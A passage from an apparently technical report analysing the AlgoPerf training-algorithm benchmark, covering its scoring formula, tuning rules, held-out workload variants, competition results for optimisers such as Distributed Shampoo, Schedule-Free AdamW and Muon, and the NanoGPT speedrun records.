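An entry's curve shows the share of workloads on which it took at most $\tau$ times as long as the fastest entry. At $\tau = 1$, this is the share on which the entry was the fastest. At $\tau = 1.5$, it also includes workloads on which the entry took up to 50% longer than the fastest. A robust entry's curve climbs quickly to 1, while the curve of an entry that is fastest on two of eight workloads and fails the other six stays flat at 0.25.

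The benchmark score is the area under the curve between 1 and 4, divided by 3 so that an entry that wins everything scores 1:

$$B_s = \frac{1}{3}\int_1^4 \rho_s(\tau)\, d\tau$$

A workload with ratio $r$ counts towards the curve from $\tau = r$ onwards, which covers $4 - r$ of the interval's total length of 3. The score is therefore an average over workloads:

$$B_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{4 - r_{s,w}}{3}\right)$$

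The fastest entry on a workload gets full credit, an entry that takes twice as long gets two-thirds, and one that takes four times as long or more gets nothing.

| Constructed entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Fastest on one of eight workloads, fails the other seven | 0.125 |
| Takes 3 times the best time on all eight | 0.333 |
| Fastest on seven, fails one | 0.875 |
| Takes 1.2 times the best time on all eight | 0.933 |

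The last entry wins no workload but scores higher than the one that wins seven. Failing a single workload lowers the score as much as being 37.5% slower than the best on all eight. Each workload contributes at most an eighth of the score, so winning one by a factor of ten adds no more to an entry's score than winning it by 1%. The average used to measure retention has no such cap.

An average speed-up would also penalise failures less than the benchmark score does. Kasimbeg and colleagues calculated one in their analysis of the first competition, assuming that any entry that missed a target had reached it just after the time limit. CASPR Adaptive, an entry from the University of Texas at Austin, UCLA and Google, earned credit on only four of the eight workloads. It came third of eleven in the external-tuning contest by average speed-up, but eighth by benchmark score.

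The cut-off of four is somewhat arbitrary, as Dahl and colleagues admit. It seems to matter little for the ranking, which stayed mostly the same when Kasimbeg and colleagues tried other values.

A more serious drawback is that every score depends on the other entries. CASPR Adaptive reached the molecular-properties target in 12% of the time limit, so three entries that needed 57% to 61% of the limit got no credit for that workload, even though they also reached the target in time. For the same reason, scores from different years are not comparable. A winner with 0.6 may train networks faster than an earlier winner with 0.8 that competed against slower entries. Dahl and colleagues recommend measuring progress over time by the geometric mean of the best entry's raw training times.

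### How the rulesets charge for tuning

According to MLCommons' *AlgoPerf*, training under external tuning stops once one of the parallel trials reaches the target, so the time the other trials take does not count against the entrant. But only a few trials are allowed, so a search space full of poor settings will often produce no success.

Suppose a share $p$ of the settings in a search space reach the target on some workload. A set of $k$ random tries includes at least one of them with probability $q = 1 - (1-p)^k$. An entry's time is the median of five repeats, so it is finite only if at least three of them succeed:

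$$P = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} q^j (1-q)^{5-j}$$

| Share of settings that reach the target | Chance of a finite time, 5 tries | Chance of a finite time, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 75% |
| 10% | 33% | 99% |
| 30% | 96% | nearly 100% |

An optimiser that works at one in ten settings would usually pass with the 20 tries of the 2023 design but would usually fail with the five of the first competition. The organisers' sampling spreads the tries more evenly than independent random draws would, which changes these chances slightly.

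Dahl and colleagues set the targets using 200-run searches, in which the Nesterov and heavy-ball versions of SGD with momentum produced the best result on three of the eight workloads. With 20 tries from a search space, neither version's median result reached any target, although some individual runs reached the targets for ResNet-50 and MRI reconstruction.

Under self-tuning rules, the time an entry spends tuning counts towards its total. Suppose an entry would take ten hours with its default setting and spends two hours testing alternatives. If the best alternative takes seven hours, the total is nine and the search has saved an hour. If it takes nine hours, the total is eleven and the search has added an hour.

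Neither ruleset accounts for everything a user would have to find out. As Kasimbeg and colleagues point out, entrants can learn from the published targets and time limits how good a result is achievable and roughly how long to train, which nobody knows on a new task. Entrants can then set the length of their learning-rate schedules accordingly.

The first competition also dropped a safeguard against choosing settings with the same data used to score them. In the 2023 design, the organisers would pick the setting that reached a validation target soonest, then score it by how long it took to reach a separate target on test data. The competition used only the validation target, which made it simpler to run.

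### Lists of stored settings

External tuning still lets an entrant tune for individual workloads. Instead of a search space, an entrant may submit an OptList, a fixed list with as many settings as there are tries. The organisers draw from it without replacement, so they run every setting on every workload and keep the fastest. If the list contains the best setting for each known workload, this search finds the right one each time. The entry then works like a lookup table, but it passes the information-and-action test because it has no code that identifies a workload. A list also guarantees that the organisers try a setting that works on only one workload, which random draws from a search space could miss.

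Dahl and colleagues built such lists for four optimisers. They took the 200 settings from each optimiser's broad search and ranked them separately on each of the eight workloads. Then they went round the workloads in turn, each time adding the best setting that was not yet on the list, until it had 20. They compared the lists with two ordinary search spaces, one of which also varied the momentum setting $\beta_1$:

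| Optimiser | Search space, $\beta_1$ fixed at 0.9 | Search space, $\beta_1$ tuned | List of 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.725 |
| NAdamW | 0.600 | 0.850 | 0.836 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0 | 0 | 0.233 |
| Heavy-ball momentum | 0 | 0 | 0.231 |

AdamW gained 0.125, the value of a win on one extra workload. The two momentum methods went from no credit to nearly the value of two wins. Their best settings lie so far apart that any search space wide enough to include them also contains many bad ones, which a list of settings can leave out. For NAdamW, a list was no better than a good search space.

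The comparison understates how much both approaches depend on the benchmark. Dahl and colleagues set the limits of the search spaces using the best learning rates and weight decays from the same eight workloads, so a search space also contains information about those workloads, though less precise information than a list does. The scores also exclude the held-out workloads, which the organisers had not yet drawn.

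Dahl and colleagues still allow lists, because a varied list might be useful in practice. Someone with a new task and 20 machines could try all 20 settings at once, and one might well work. They add that the compute-intensive search behind a list is justified only if the list works on new workloads, and they relied on the held-out workloads to test that. They also admit that 20 tries may be too many for a benchmark with so few workloads.

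The first competition reduced the problem by cutting the number of tries to five. A list of five settings cannot include a separate best setting for each of eight workloads, so at least three workloads must be run with a setting chosen for another workload or as a compromise. The main reason for the cut was cost, but Kasimbeg and colleagues also cite a lower risk of overfitting. Four of the ten external-tuning entries used lists of five, including the two that finished first and second. This shows that strong competitors thought five chosen points were better than five random ones, but it is not evidence that either of the top two entries was over-specialised.

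### How the organisers made the variants

The held-out workloads came from a pool of 24 variants, three for each base workload. Some replaced the activation function, the nonlinear function that a network applies to each unit's output. Others changed the type or position of the normalisation layers, the scale of the initial weights, or the number and width of the layers. Entrants could read the full list in advance, but nobody, including the organisers, knew which variants the draw would select.

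Dahl and colleagues wanted each variant to resemble a change a practitioner might make. It also had to be trainable within the original time limit and differ enough from the original workload to need new hyperparameters. A few changes look artificial but imitate a real difficulty. One multiplies a quantity inside the Transformer's attention layers, which makes a small translation model unstable in a way larger Transformers often are.

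To screen a candidate variant, they trained it with the same 200 NAdamW settings they had used to set the base workload's target. As a rule of thumb, they accepted a variant only if its best result was within 10% of the original. They then checked where the base workload's best setting ranked among the 200 on the variant, and where the variant's best setting ranked on the base workload. Both ranks had to be far enough from first, in their judgement, to show that settings did not carry over in either direction.

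These are the results for some of the variants, where rank 1 means that the base workload's best setting was also the best for the variant:

| Variant | Best NAdamW result on the variant | Result with the base workload's best setting | Rank out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer, last normalisation layer removed | 8.4% word errors | 8.4% word errors | 1 |
| Conformer, new activation function (GELU) | 7.9% word errors | 7.9% word errors | 2 |
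| Molecular properties, altered layers | 0.269 | 0.252 | 15 |
| DeepSpeech, new activation function (TanH) | 13.1% word errors | 17.8% word errors | 32 |
| Translation, post-LN | 30.2 BLEU | 11.2 BLEU | 76 |
| Translation, gated layers and TanH | 30.2 BLEU | 0 BLEU | 82 |

An entry that used only NAdamW's best setting for the base workload would fail the translation variants completely, but the Conformer variants would hardly test it. For the Conformer and ResNet-50, Dahl and colleagues found no variant that changed the ranks substantially, so they settled for variants whose best learning rate differed from the base workload's when they varied only the learning rate.

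They first hoped to generate variants automatically. For the molecular-properties network, they defined a random distribution over layer sizes, normalisation, activation functions and several other features, and drew 60 networks from it. Tuning each one with 100 settings of Nesterov momentum took 6,000 runs. Only 16 networks came close enough to the original result. On all but one of these, the base workload's best setting did about as well as any other, and the exception had a different activation function. Each revision of the distribution would have required thousands more runs, so they designed the variants by hand instead.

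There is little theory to predict when a change to a workload will require new settings. Dahl and colleagues acknowledge that, in the finished set of variants, three variants of one workload may all suit the same new setting, and that variants of different workloads often repeat the same kind of change.

### What failing a variant costs

To get credit for its time on a base workload, an entry must reach the targets on both that workload and its held-out variant within the time limit, and must take no more than four times as long as the fastest entry on each. Otherwise, its time on the base workload counts as infinite. When finding the fastest time on a variant, the organisers ignore entries that failed the base workload, so an entry that works only on the variant cannot eliminate the others.

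The time on the variant does not otherwise affect the score. Dahl and colleagues reason that the base version is most relevant in practice, so it alone should determine the speed. The gate therefore catches entries that break on a variant but usually misses those that only lose their advantage there. For example, an entry could recognise ResNet-50, load a stored setting and halve its training time, but use a standard NAdamW setting on any network it does not recognise. On a variant it would perform like other entries, pass the gate and keep full credit for its speed on the base workload. The rules prohibit such an entry, but someone has to notice it. An entrant who submits a list of five settings can do something similar within the rules by specialising four of them and making the fifth a safe default.

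A crude fingerprint based on parameter shapes would still match some workload variants, because changing the activation function or the initial weights leaves those shapes unchanged. Three of the six variants in the first competition kept the same shapes.

The organisers had planned to draw one variant for each of the eight base workloads, but to save computing time they drew only one for each of the six datasets. The draw selected ResNet-50 over the Vision Transformer and the Conformer over DeepSpeech, so there was no held-out check on scores for the Vision Transformer or DeepSpeech. Entrants could not have known the result of the draw in advance, so the change may not have weakened the deterrent to benchmark-specific tuning much.

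### Effect in the first competition

The held-out workloads cancelled seven base scores under external tuning and two under self-tuning, but the entries were less brittle than these numbers suggest. The times that Kasimbeg and colleagues published show that eight of the nine cancellations came from the four-times rule, and that in all eight the entry had reached the variant's target within the time limit. The ninth came from CASPR Adaptive, which hit an error on the translation variant before its first evaluation.

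Five of the seven cancellations under external tuning were on the molecular properties workload, where CASPR Adaptive was again the fastest. It needed 12% of the time limit on the variant too, so any entry that needed more than about 48% lost its credit.

| External-tuning entry | Share of time limit, base workload | Share of time limit, variant | Credit for the base workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPR Adaptive | 12% | 12% | kept |
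| Distributed Shampoo | 18% | 19% | kept |
| LAWA Queue | 25% | 24% | kept |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 29% | 61% | cancelled |
| Generalized Adam | 31% | 64% | cancelled |
| Cyclic LR | 38% | 51% | cancelled |
| NAdamW baseline | 42% | 68% | cancelled |
| NadamP | 43% | 74% | cancelled |

The rule did reflect a real difference in speed. Three entries were as fast on the variant as on the original, while Schedule-Free AdamW and Generalized Adam took about twice as long. But both still trained the variant within the limit, and whether they kept their credit depended on one very fast rival.

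Other results suggest that the variants were often easier than the originals. Under external tuning, entries reached the target on a variant but failed the base workload in eight cases, four of them involving ResNet-50. The click-prediction variant was especially easy. Entries reached its target in 3% to 14% of the time limit, compared with 65% to 94% for the original. Its target was a loss of 0.1297, while the original required 0.1237. Small differences in loss matter greatly on this workload. Kasimbeg and colleagues reported in 2026 that a 10% easier target cut NAdamW's time on it by about 95%.

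When Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the first competition's scores without the held-out rules, only two entries changed places. CASPR Adaptive regained its translation score and moved ahead of Amos, an entry based on a variant of Adam. The gaps between entries also changed, including the lead of the winner, Distributed Shampoo. It beat Schedule-Free AdamW by 0.78 to 0.71 under the held-out rules, but the published times imply that its lead would have been only about 0.01 if Schedule-Free AdamW had kept its credit for molecular properties.

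### The case for dropping held-out workloads

Kasimbeg and colleagues concluded from the first competition that the drawbacks of held-out workloads probably outweigh their benefits. The six held-out variants accounted for 38% of the total time limit for one pass through all 14 workloads. They also took a lot of work to design and implement, and the organisers could not select them until all entries were frozen. Kasimbeg and colleagues proposed replacing the six with one or two additional base workloads, such as a language model or an image generator, which they expected to provide similar benefits with less time and work.

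There are good reasons for this exchange. A new base workload contributes directly to the score, so an entry has to be fast on it, not just adequate. Settings transfer worst between different kinds of task, and language modelling differs from click prediction far more than two versions of ResNet-50 differ from each other. Each additional workload also makes it harder for a short list of settings to cover them all.

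But entrants know the base workloads in advance, so they can tune to the new ones as they did to the old. In the earlier model of 1,000 methods of varying quality, increasing the number of workloads from eight to ten raises the share of the winner's advantage that carries over to new tasks from 67% to 71%. This small improvement comes from averaging out luck over more tasks, not from testing on unseen ones.

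The other objection is that a deterrent can work without leaving any trace in the results. If every entrant avoided brittle settings because of the threat of a random variant, the variants would cancel few scores, and removing them afterwards would hardly change the ranking. Kasimbeg and colleagues recognise this and say that the full effect is hard to quantify. Their recalculation cannot show what entrants would have submitted without the threat of held-out workloads, because it covers only algorithms designed under that threat.

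Measuring the deterrent effect of held-out workloads would require a comparison with a contest that had none, and even then the entrants and algorithms would differ. Organisers could preserve the deterrent and save most of the computing time by announcing that variants might be drawn, but running them only for the highest-scoring entries. Most entrants would face the same uncertainty, though the organisers would still have to design the variants.

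Version 1 appears to have dropped held-out workloads. The 2026 report describes a score with no held-out condition, and the workload added in version 1 is a language model, as the earlier proposal had suggested. The report does not list the removal among the main changes.

Losing the held-out workloads probably does modest harm to the self-tuning track, because the time an entry spends trying each stored setting counts as training time. The external-tuning track still accepts lists of settings, and without held-out workloads to test them, the number of tries is the main limit on how closely a list can fit the known workloads.

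## What the AlgoPerf results show about general progress

The first AlgoPerf competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams, of which MLCommons could score 15. Under external tuning, five of the ten scored entries beat a NAdamW baseline. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, is Meta's version of Shampoo for training on several processors at once, and it needed 28% less time than the baseline on average. Under self-tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, needing 8% less time on average. The organisers had tuned a separate baseline for each ruleset, so these gains are unlikely to be the result of poorly tuned baselines.

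### Why reliability decided the ranking

The table shows the external-tuning results that Kasimbeg and colleagues published for the first competition. The third column gives the number of workloads on which each entry earned any credit after the rules on held-out workloads and very slow runs are applied.

| Entry | Score | Workloads with credit (of 8) | Average saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 0.78 | 7 | 28% |
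| Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.71 | 6 | 27% |
| Generalized Adam | 0.64 | 6 | 11% |
| Cyclic LR | 0.63 | 6 | 11% |
| NadamP | 0.59 | 6 | 3% |
| NAdamW baseline | 0.57 | 6 | 0% |
| Amos | 0.49 | 5 | 1% |
| CASPR Adaptive | 0.47 | 4 | 24% |
| LAWA Queue | 0.37 | 4 | 8% |
| LAWA EMA | 0.34 | 4 | −9% |
| Schedule-Free Prodigy | 0.00 | 0 | −16% |

The ranking follows the third column exactly, and speed separates only entries that earned credit on the same number of workloads. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two workloads, click prediction and the Vision Transformer. On translation, it took more than twice as long as Schedule-Free AdamW. It won because it reached seven of the eight targets and was within about 15% of the best time on five of them.

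No entry reached all eight targets. Only Generalized Adam, whose search space covered both Adam-style rules and SGD, earned a valid time on ResNet-50, and it used 97% of the time limit. It missed the Conformer's target. Distributed Shampoo, NadamP and the baseline each reached the ResNet-50 target in at least one of their five repeats, but a valid time requires three. Kasimbeg and colleagues suspect that the search that set this target suited ResNet-50 unusually well, because researchers have studied the network for so long.

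CASPR Adaptive's high average shows how little a failure lowers an average speed-up. Its program crashed on click prediction, where the baseline needed 94% of the time limit, so the crash counted as a run only 6% slower than the baseline's. It trained the molecular-properties network in 29% of the baseline's time, and without that workload its average saving would fall from 24% to about 13%. A user with a new task would care more about the three targets it missed than about its average.

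The winner's 28% average also covers a wide range of results. Distributed Shampoo saved 57% of the baseline's time on molecular properties and 53% on the Vision Transformer, but only 5% on DeepSpeech and 7% on translation, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular new task. Distributed Shampoo's first place depends less on any single workload. When Kasimbeg and colleagues removed one workload at a time and recalculated the scores, it stayed first in seven cases out of eight. The exception was molecular properties, without which Schedule-Free AdamW won by 0.81 to 0.77.

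### What a single setting can do

The self-tuning version of Schedule-Free AdamW used one setting for every workload. It took 8% less time than its baseline on average, but the results varied widely. It took roughly 30% less time on MRI reconstruction, the Vision Transformer and molecular property prediction, but 35% longer on DeepSpeech and 12% longer on translation.

The same team also entered Schedule-Free AdamW under external tuning, which gives a rough measure of how much tuning helped. Trying five settings cut training time by 5% to 16% on six workloads and by 65% on translation. The self-tuning version was still about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline on the seven workloads that both trained, even though the baseline had five tries on each. This is probably the most useful result of the first competition for someone with a single machine.

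Another way to avoid tuning is to have the algorithm find its own learning rate. For convex losses, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in, and whose gradients are never longer than $G$, theory gives the best constant learning rate for $K$ steps as

$$\eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{K}}$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. Nobody knows $D$ in advance, so "learning-rate-free" methods estimate it during training. One of them, DoG, uses the furthest distance that the parameters have moved from the start so far. Prodigy, which the last-placed external-tuning entry combined with schedule-free averaging, uses a more elaborate estimate.

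In a separate study of these methods, Kasimbeg and colleagues trained AlgoPerf's eight original workloads with one fixed setting per method. With the default values from the literature, the learning-rate-free methods did poorly compared with AdamW and NAdamW, which also used one setting throughout. The researchers then searched for settings that worked well across all eight workloads. Some methods improved greatly, but the best of them still scored slightly below NAdamW tuned in the same way.

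That search used the same workloads as the test, so the improved scores are biased upward for both sides. The study also found that doing well still required choosing a training length, or making an equivalent choice of schedule, and that the right choice depended on the workload. Most of these methods therefore remove one setting but still leave the user with another that is nearly as awkward to choose.

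### Version 1

Kasimbeg and colleagues published the results for version 1 in 2026, covering 13 self-tuning entries on nine workloads. Some algorithms appear twice because the benchmark accepts code for either of two software libraries, PyTorch and JAX. The last column gives the scores when every target is 10% easier.

| Entry | Library | Score | Targets reached (of 9) | Score, easier targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
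| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 | PyTorch | 0.568 | 6 | 0.607 |
| AdEMAMix, equivalent to AdamW | PyTorch | 0.519 | 6 | 0.521 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | PyTorch | 0.467 | 5 | 0.579 |
| NAdamW, baseline from the first competition | JAX | 0.451 | 5 | 0.493 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 | JAX | 0.441 | 5 | 0.685 |
| Muon | PyTorch | 0.423 | 4 | 0.599 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | JAX | 0.411 | 5 | 0.556 |
| NAdamW | JAX | 0.384 | 4 | 0.375 |
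| Cautious NAdamW | JAX | 0.314 | 4 | 0.401 |
| Muon | JAX | 0.285 | 3 | 0.451 |
| Lion | PyTorch | 0.278 | 4 | 0.444 |
| AdEMAMix | PyTorch | 0.246 | 3 | 0.625 |
| DiLoCo (on a single worker) | JAX | 0.130 | 2 | 0.232 |

An updated version of Schedule-Free AdamW won again, but it missed the targets for ResNet-50, the Vision Transformer and the new language model. No entry reached the ResNet-50 target.

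The update corrected a mismatch that had spoiled the first version's results on ResNet-50. Schedule-Free AdamW computes gradients at one set of parameters but evaluates the model at the averaged ones. Batch normalisation stores the typical mean and variance of each layer's outputs during training and uses them when the model is evaluated. The first version collected these statistics at the parameters used for gradients, so they did not fit the averaged ones. The new version collects them at the averaged parameters, with an extra pass through the network every third step. This made training on ResNet-50 stable, but the accuracy still fell short of the target.

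Schedule-Free AdamW v2 scored 0.049 higher than the second-placed entry, which was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. That lead is less than half of the 0.111 that a single workload can add to the score. On the five workloads that both trained successfully, Schedule-Free AdamW v2 was faster on three, level on one and slower on one, and needed about 14% less time on average. It also reached the DeepSpeech target, which the second-placed entry missed, but failed on the language model, which that entry trained successfully.

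The choice of library made more difference than that. The PyTorch version of the winning algorithm came first and the JAX version fifth, a gap of 0.127. In the first competition, the organisers had brought the two libraries' training times for AdamW to within about 12% of each other on every workload. In version 1, a DeepSpeech step of Schedule-Free AdamW v2 took more than five times as long in JAX as in PyTorch, partly because the organisers had switched off a faster JAX routine that calculated gradients wrongly. On ResNet-50, a step took 2.4 times as long in PyTorch as in JAX, and Kasimbeg and colleagues are still investigating why.

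| Workload | PyTorch entries that reached the target | JAX entries that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 0 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| Conformer | 2 of 6 | 0 of 7 |
| DeepSpeech | 2 of 6 | 0 of 7 |

On these three workloads, success tracked the library more closely than the algorithm. Between them, the two versions of Schedule-Free AdamW v2 reached eight of the nine targets. Comparisons within one library are therefore safer. Schedule-Free AdamW v2 beats the AdamW-like entry in PyTorch but scores slightly below the old NAdamW baseline in JAX (0.441 against 0.451). The results support the claim that, without a learning-rate decay that depends on the length of training, Schedule-Free AdamW is at least about as good as well-tuned AdamW across these tasks. They give much weaker support to the claim that it is generally faster.

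### An AdEMAMix entry that behaved like AdamW

The second-placed entry carried the name AdEMAMix, but the mechanism that defines AdEMAMix was hardly active in it. In AdEMAMix's update, the slow average of past gradients, $m_2$, has a weight $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m_1 + \alpha\, m_2}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_t\right)$$

Without the term $\alpha\, m_2$, this is AdamW. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* reports that training diverged early if the slow average had a long memory from the start. It therefore raises both $\alpha$ and the length of the memory gradually over a warmup, usually as long as the whole run. In one experiment with runs of over a million steps, the warmup lasted 500,000 steps.

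The AlgoPerf entry also used a 500,000-step warmup on every workload. The runs were planned to last between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so every run ended less than a quarter of the way through the warmup. The table shows how far the warmup had progressed when the entry reached each target. The last column assumes a final $\alpha$ of 5, a typical value in the original paper.

| Workload | Steps to the target | Share of the warmup completed | Weight of the slow average |
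|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | 8,371 | 1.7% | 0.08 |
| MRI reconstruction | 10,206 | 2.0% | 0.10 |
| Molecular properties | 27,247 | 5.4% | 0.27 |
| Language modelling | 44,503 | 8.9% | 0.45 |
| Conformer | 67,706 | 13.5% | 0.68 |
| Translation | 112,742 | 22.5% | 1.13 |

The fast average always has a weight of 1, and the slow average has a weight of $\alpha$. On the shorter workloads, the slow average contributed almost nothing. Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that $\alpha$ stayed near zero throughout and that the entry did well because it had become a well-tuned AdamW. The entry may have been less like AdamW on translation, if its final $\alpha$ was near 5. A rerun with $\alpha$ fixed at zero would show how much the slow average added.

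The other AdEMAMix entry used the mechanism properly. Its warmup lasted 60% of each workload's planned steps, and its other hyperparameters were those of the best shared setting in the 100-setting search behind the retention figures. It came twelfth, with a score of 0.246. It tied for fastest of the 13 entries on the language model, taking 29% less time than the AdamW-like entry. But it reached only two other targets, for MRI reconstruction and molecular properties.

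The second-placed entry broke no rule. It used one configuration for all tasks, recognised no workload, and would run sensibly on a new one. It is good evidence that a carefully tuned AdamW still beats most newer methods when each has to use one setting for all tasks. It is not evidence for slow gradient averages, although someone who read only the leaderboard would have thought so. The information-and-action test does not catch this error, because it checks whether an entry is general, not whether the idea in its name produced the result. Kasimbeg and colleagues found the problem by comparing one constant with the lengths of the runs.

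The score does not even predict how the same code would behave elsewhere. In a run of a million steps, the warmup would finish halfway through, and the entry would then run as a true AdEMAMix.

The genuine AdEMAMix entry's twelfth place is not a good reason to dismiss the method either. The search drew 100 samples over seven settings, so it may well have missed a better configuration. When all the targets are 10% easier, the genuine entry rises to second place and the AdamW-like one drops to seventh. Both then reach the same seven targets, and the genuine entry is faster on four, level on two and slightly slower on one. Its slow average seems to have helped on most tasks until the last stretch of training, where this shared configuration fell short.

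### Muon's settings and Muon's code

Muon's two entries used different libraries, code and hyperparameters, and their scores differed by 0.139. To separate the causes, Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one thing at a time and calculated what each version would have scored against the other entries.

| Library | Code | Hyperparameters | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAX | basic | from the JAX entry | 0.285 | |
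| PyTorch | basic | from the JAX entry | 0.297 | +0.012 |
| PyTorch | sharded | from the JAX entry | 0.314 | +0.017 |
| PyTorch | sharded | from the PyTorch entry | 0.423 | +0.109 |
| PyTorch | basic | from the PyTorch entry | 0.383 | −0.040 |

In the basic code, all four processors repeat the same calculation on every weight matrix. The sharded code divides the matrices among the processors, which then exchange the results. Sharding saves the most time on click prediction and translation, where large matrices make up most of the model. It saves almost no time on the language model, where the forward and backward passes take up most of each step.

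Nearly four-fifths of the gap came from the hyperparameters. Both sets were legitimate and fixed across all nine workloads, but one would have put Muon tenth and the other put it sixth. Neither set was better on every workload. Of the two, only the JAX entry reached the targets for MRI reconstruction and the Vision Transformer, and only the PyTorch entry reached those for click prediction, molecular properties and translation. Muon's sixth place therefore mostly reflects how well someone chose a single compromise between the workloads.

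The benefit of the faster code also depended on the settings. Sharding added 0.017 with the first set and 0.040 with the second. One likely reason is that the JAX entry's runs on molecular properties and translation levelled off below the target, and faster steps do little to help a run that has stopped improving.

### Easier targets

A run that just misses its target earns the same score as one that diverges in the first minute. This penalises algorithms that get close quickly, so Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the ranking with easier targets. Muon's PyTorch entry rose from sixth to fourth when the targets were 10% easier, and to first when they were 12% easier. The updated Schedule-Free AdamW in PyTorch did well at every level, though it lost the lead.

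Making the targets 10% easier allows an image classifier an error rate of 24.8% on ImageNet instead of 22.6%. The relaxed ranking is more relevant to someone who wants a rough model soon, perhaps to decide which of several designs to develop, than to someone who needs the last two percentage points. The strict ranking is more relevant to the second user, and Muon is less impressive there with a single shared setting.

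Making every target easier by the same percentage helps more on some workloads than others. With a 10% easier target, the NAdamW baseline saves nearly all of its time on click prediction, but only about a quarter on the language model. The order at the top is also fragile, because the first four scores at 10% lie between 0.599 and 0.685, and modest changes in a few training times can reorder them. Kasimbeg and colleagues note that the scores move less than the ranks.

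### Limits of AlgoPerf as evidence

Each round used a single machine with one type of Nvidia processor. An optimiser's time-to-result depends on how fast the hardware performs each kind of calculation, so the ranking could change on other processors or across many machines. DiLoCo, which came last, is an extreme case because it is designed to reduce communication between machines, and the contest involved no such communication.

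The models are also small by current standards. The longest time limit in version 1, before the extra allowance for self-tuning, is under 18 hours on four processors. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the advantage of matrix-based optimisers over AdamW shrank as models grew. Distributed Shampoo is matrix-based, so its 28% saving may not hold for much larger models. The 2026 results for version 1 cover only self-tuning, and none of the 13 entries uses Shampoo, so AlgoPerf offers no direct comparison between Shampoo and Muon.

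AlgoPerf probably understates the practical value of Schedule-Free AdamW, which does not need to know the training length in advance. Entrants know roughly how long to train on each workload, but on a new task, users of the competing optimisers would have to guess the training length or do extra runs to find it.

The workloads are also public, and designers can revise an algorithm after seeing where it failed, as they did with the batch-normalisation repair. That repair is harmless, since the mismatch would affect any network with batch normalisation, but a change that suited only ResNet-50 could have been made the same way. Ahmed Khaled and Alice Yang, who co-wrote the 2026 report, also helped to invent Schedule-Free AdamW. Outsiders can check the first competition's results against the training logs that MLCommons has released. MLCommons does not appear to have published a newer ranking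 between October and early December 2026.

The language model provides an apparently unplanned test of the older entries. It joined the benchmark after the first competition, so it was a new workload for them if they kept their original settings, as their descriptions suggest. The old NAdamW baseline reached the target in 43% of the time limit, faster than the newer NAdamW entry. The JAX version of the original Schedule-Free AdamW took 27%, level with AdEMAMix for the best time, but the PyTorch version missed the target. Two successes in three attempts on a different kind of task are encouraging, but many people already use AdamW to train language models, so its relatives were more likely to succeed on this task than on most other new ones.

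## Speed contests on a single language-model task

AlgoPerf discourages entrants from fitting an algorithm to its workloads, but the NanoGPT speedrun has only one workload and lets entrants fit almost everything to it. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, challenges anyone to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on the FineWeb web-text dataset as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 27. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which took 45 minutes on the same hardware.

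Entrants may change the model, the optimiser, the batch size, the sequence length and the code. The February 2025 rules forbid changes to the training or validation text stream, which excluded a 2.77-minute run that used a better tokeniser. They also ban some compiler options that save a few seconds of training but can add half an hour of untimed preparation.

Runs with different random seeds end at slightly different losses, so entrants must submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that their average loss is no higher than 3.28. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.002, an entry that averages 3.278 would need about nine runs to pass, and one that averages 3.279 would need about 25. The test establishes that an entry reaches the target, but not that its newest change caused the saving in time. Any saving counts, however small, and one record lowered the time from 169 to 168.7 seconds.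 The language-model contest with the 16-megabyte limit, which ranks entries by loss, is stricter. According to *Record submissions*, a new record there must pass the same significance test and also beat the old one by at least 0.005.

### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

The table gives examples of the changes that produced the savings, taken from Jordan's record list and the one in Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026). The classification is approximate because many records combine several kinds of change.

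| Kind of change | Example | Time before and after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Muon replaces AdamW | 31.4 to 24.9 min | 21% |
| Optimiser | NorMuon, a variant of Muon | 141.5 to 140.7 s | 0.6% |
| Architecture | new activation function, normalised attention, zero initial weights | 22.3 to 15.2 min | 32% |
| Architecture | an extra vector for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 104.9 to 99.3 s | 5.3% |
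| Systems code | processors share Muon's calculations | 15.2 to 13.1 min | 14% |
| Systems code | newer version of PyTorch | 13.1 to 12.0 min | 8% |
| Retuned constant | limit on the model's output scores lowered from 30 to 15 | 214.2 to 204 s | 4.8% |
| Retuned constant | smaller batch | 179.5 to 176 s | 2.0% |
| Fit to the dataset | a software limit tightened to match FineWeb's documents | 86.1 to 85.6 s | 0.6% |
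| Evaluation | impossible continuations ruled out during validation | 67.8 to 67.6 s | 0.4% |

The first 21 records made training 15 times faster. Muon, the contest's best-known product, contributed a factor of about 1.6, including its early refinements and the sharing of its calculations. All the other changes contributed a factor of about 9.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis of the contest's records, also attributes the largest share of the gains to architecture. Its author had Claude assign each record to one category and spot-checked the results. The analysis estimates that nearly all the savings came from doing fewer calculations, and that faster execution of the same calculations contributed a factor of only 1.1. That seems low, because sharing Muon's work and upgrading PyTorch together gave a factor of 1.27. Both figures could be right if other changes made the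 processors less efficient and offset much of that gain.

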